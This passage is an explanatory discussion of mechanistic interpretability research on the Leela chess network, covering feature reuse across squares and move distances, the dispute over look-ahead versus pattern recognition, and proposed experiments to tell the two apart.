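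Each head in Leela reads from and writes to the third and fifth moves' squares with the same weights, which should encourage reuse. The two sums don't have a shared interface like this. Leela's design doesn't encourage sharing between layers in the same way, because the layers have separate weights.

Lin and colleagues found clear evidence of reuse across squares. In the BT4 position where White's queen can give mate by capturing on h7, one feature marks squares that a black rook defends, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When they copied its activity from g7 to h7, four later features on h7 that support the attack fell to zero, and the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. The network responded as if the rook defended h7, so the feature seems to mean the same thing on both squares.

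The small overlap between the features behind BT4's two leading candidate moves (7.05%, against 0.17% by chance) is weaker evidence about how much reuse saves, because it compares first moves, not time steps. It may also understate reuse between the candidates. Lin and colleagues label each active feature with its square. If they also count features by square, a single detector that supports one move from g7 and the other from h7 counts as two features.

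A mask could test for reuse across time more directly. Csordás and colleagues trained masks for image networks on all classes except one, then tested the masked networks on the missing class. Accuracy fell sharply, so the networks had weights they used only for that class. A researcher could train a mask for Leela on positions where the important later move is the third or the seventh, then test the masked network on positions where that move is the fifth. If it solved these positions as well as it did without the mask, Leela would have no weights needed only for the fifth move. The pattern of target squares would have to be the same at each distance, since a new pattern might also need its own weights.

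### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

Reuse is of interest partly because of a dispute over whether Leela looks ahead at all. A commenter on the online post by Jenner and colleagues argues that the network may instead recognise multi-move patterns. In the g6 puzzle, it could have learned that the knight sacrifice often works when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It could then have learned the exceptions one by one, such as a black knight on g2 guarding h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can block the check by retreating to h6.

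Patching h4 would also harm a network that recognised patterns without looking ahead. The pattern-recognition and look-ahead explanations differ in how the network obtained the information on that square, which the commenter thinks the experiments can't reveal. If training had never included a piece blocking this kind of mate, a pattern recogniser would still play the sacrifice when the bishop on d2 could block the mate. A network that looked ahead would go through the moves, find the block and reject the sacrifice.

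Jenner replied that pattern recognition and general algorithms lie on a continuum of how widely a learned mechanism applies. Suppose the network has learned from examples that a bishop on h6 can block a rook's mate on h4. A very narrow mechanism would fail if the rook gave mate from h3 instead. A slightly more general one would handle any rook mate on the h-file, and a broader one any rook mate at all. An even broader mechanism might handle mates by a bishop, or a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. Jenner guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle and cites the attention heads as the main evidence that it uses the same mechanisms in a wide range of positions.

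The commenter doesn't accept that looking ahead is just very broad pattern recognition. A player who calculates can be almost certain about a combination unlike any they have seen. They can also follow a forced line so deep that memorised patterns would be useless, because there are too many possible combinations to learn.

To separate the two, the commenter proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, while leaving one tactical theme out of the mate-prediction data. A network that looked ahead could still find those mates by using its knowledge of the moves. The commenter expects the trained network to fail. Jenner expects it to succeed if the theme is narrow, but is much less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates.

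Cruz says the results can't establish whether Leela is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching, and even describes L12H12's behaviour at different distances as "general pattern-matching mechanisms across time".

Reuse across distances is evidence against the narrowest version of pattern recognition, in which Leela learns each pattern separately for each length of line. It is weaker evidence that Leela looks ahead rather than using a broader kind of pattern recognition, because a detector for sacrifices that pull a defender away could work at any distance without following the moves in between. A network could also look ahead with separate mechanisms for each distance, as Jensen and colleagues' model does.

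L12H12 moves information directly from the fifth move to the first. This is at least as consistent with the network recognising the whole combination at once as with it calculating move by move. Move-by-move calculation would probably need a chain of similar mechanisms in successive layers, which nobody has tested for in Leela.

A network that recognises a whole sequence at once may still be planning. Jensen and colleagues say their model plans by "recognition", because it infers all the steps together instead of trying them in turn. It can find good routes for arrangements of rewards it hasn't encountered, since it encodes which steps are possible and can combine them in new ways. If Leela works like this, the commenter is right that it doesn't calculate as a person does, but it could handle combinations missing from its training.

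Leela's mistakes suggest that whatever look-ahead it does is unreliable. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela preferred. If the network could internally try both moves and judge the results as well as its value output does, it would nearly always solve these puzzles. This is a demanding standard, because the value output uses a full pass through the network for each new position, while internal look-ahead has to fit into a single pass.

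The low probability BT4 gave to the mate on h7 supports the same conclusion. When Lin and colleagues removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. A reliable check of the position one move ahead would have found the mate with or without the pawn. This is only one position, but the result is consistent with a network that combines many clues, some of them irrelevant.

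Tests on unfamiliar boards give some idea of how widely a chess network's skills apply. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a different transformer to copy the moves of Stockfish. They removed all training positions with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles, so its tactical skill largely carried over to a modest change in the pieces.

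The network did much worse on stranger boards, which had up to 15 white knights and several rooks. On these, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice. Mészáros and colleagues didn't examine the network's internal state, so their results don't show whether it used the same mechanisms on the new boards.

A similar test that hides one distance instead of certain pieces would help resolve the dispute. A researcher could train a small chess network on games, leaving out positions where a chosen tactical pattern decides the game at the fifth move but keeping those where it does so at the third. If the network still found the fifth-move combinations, it would have applied what it learned at one distance to the other. The results on looped transformers suggest that this is more likely if one layer can do the computation for both distances than if a later layer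 has to repeat it.

The network could succeed without following the line move by move. *Beyond the Training Horizon* found that looped transformers can solve longer problems than they trained on without reproducing the intended intermediate steps. The researcher would also need puzzles in which the combination fails only because of a fourth-move defence of a kind missing from the training games. A network that followed the line should reject the combination, while one that relied on familiar patterns would probably still play it.
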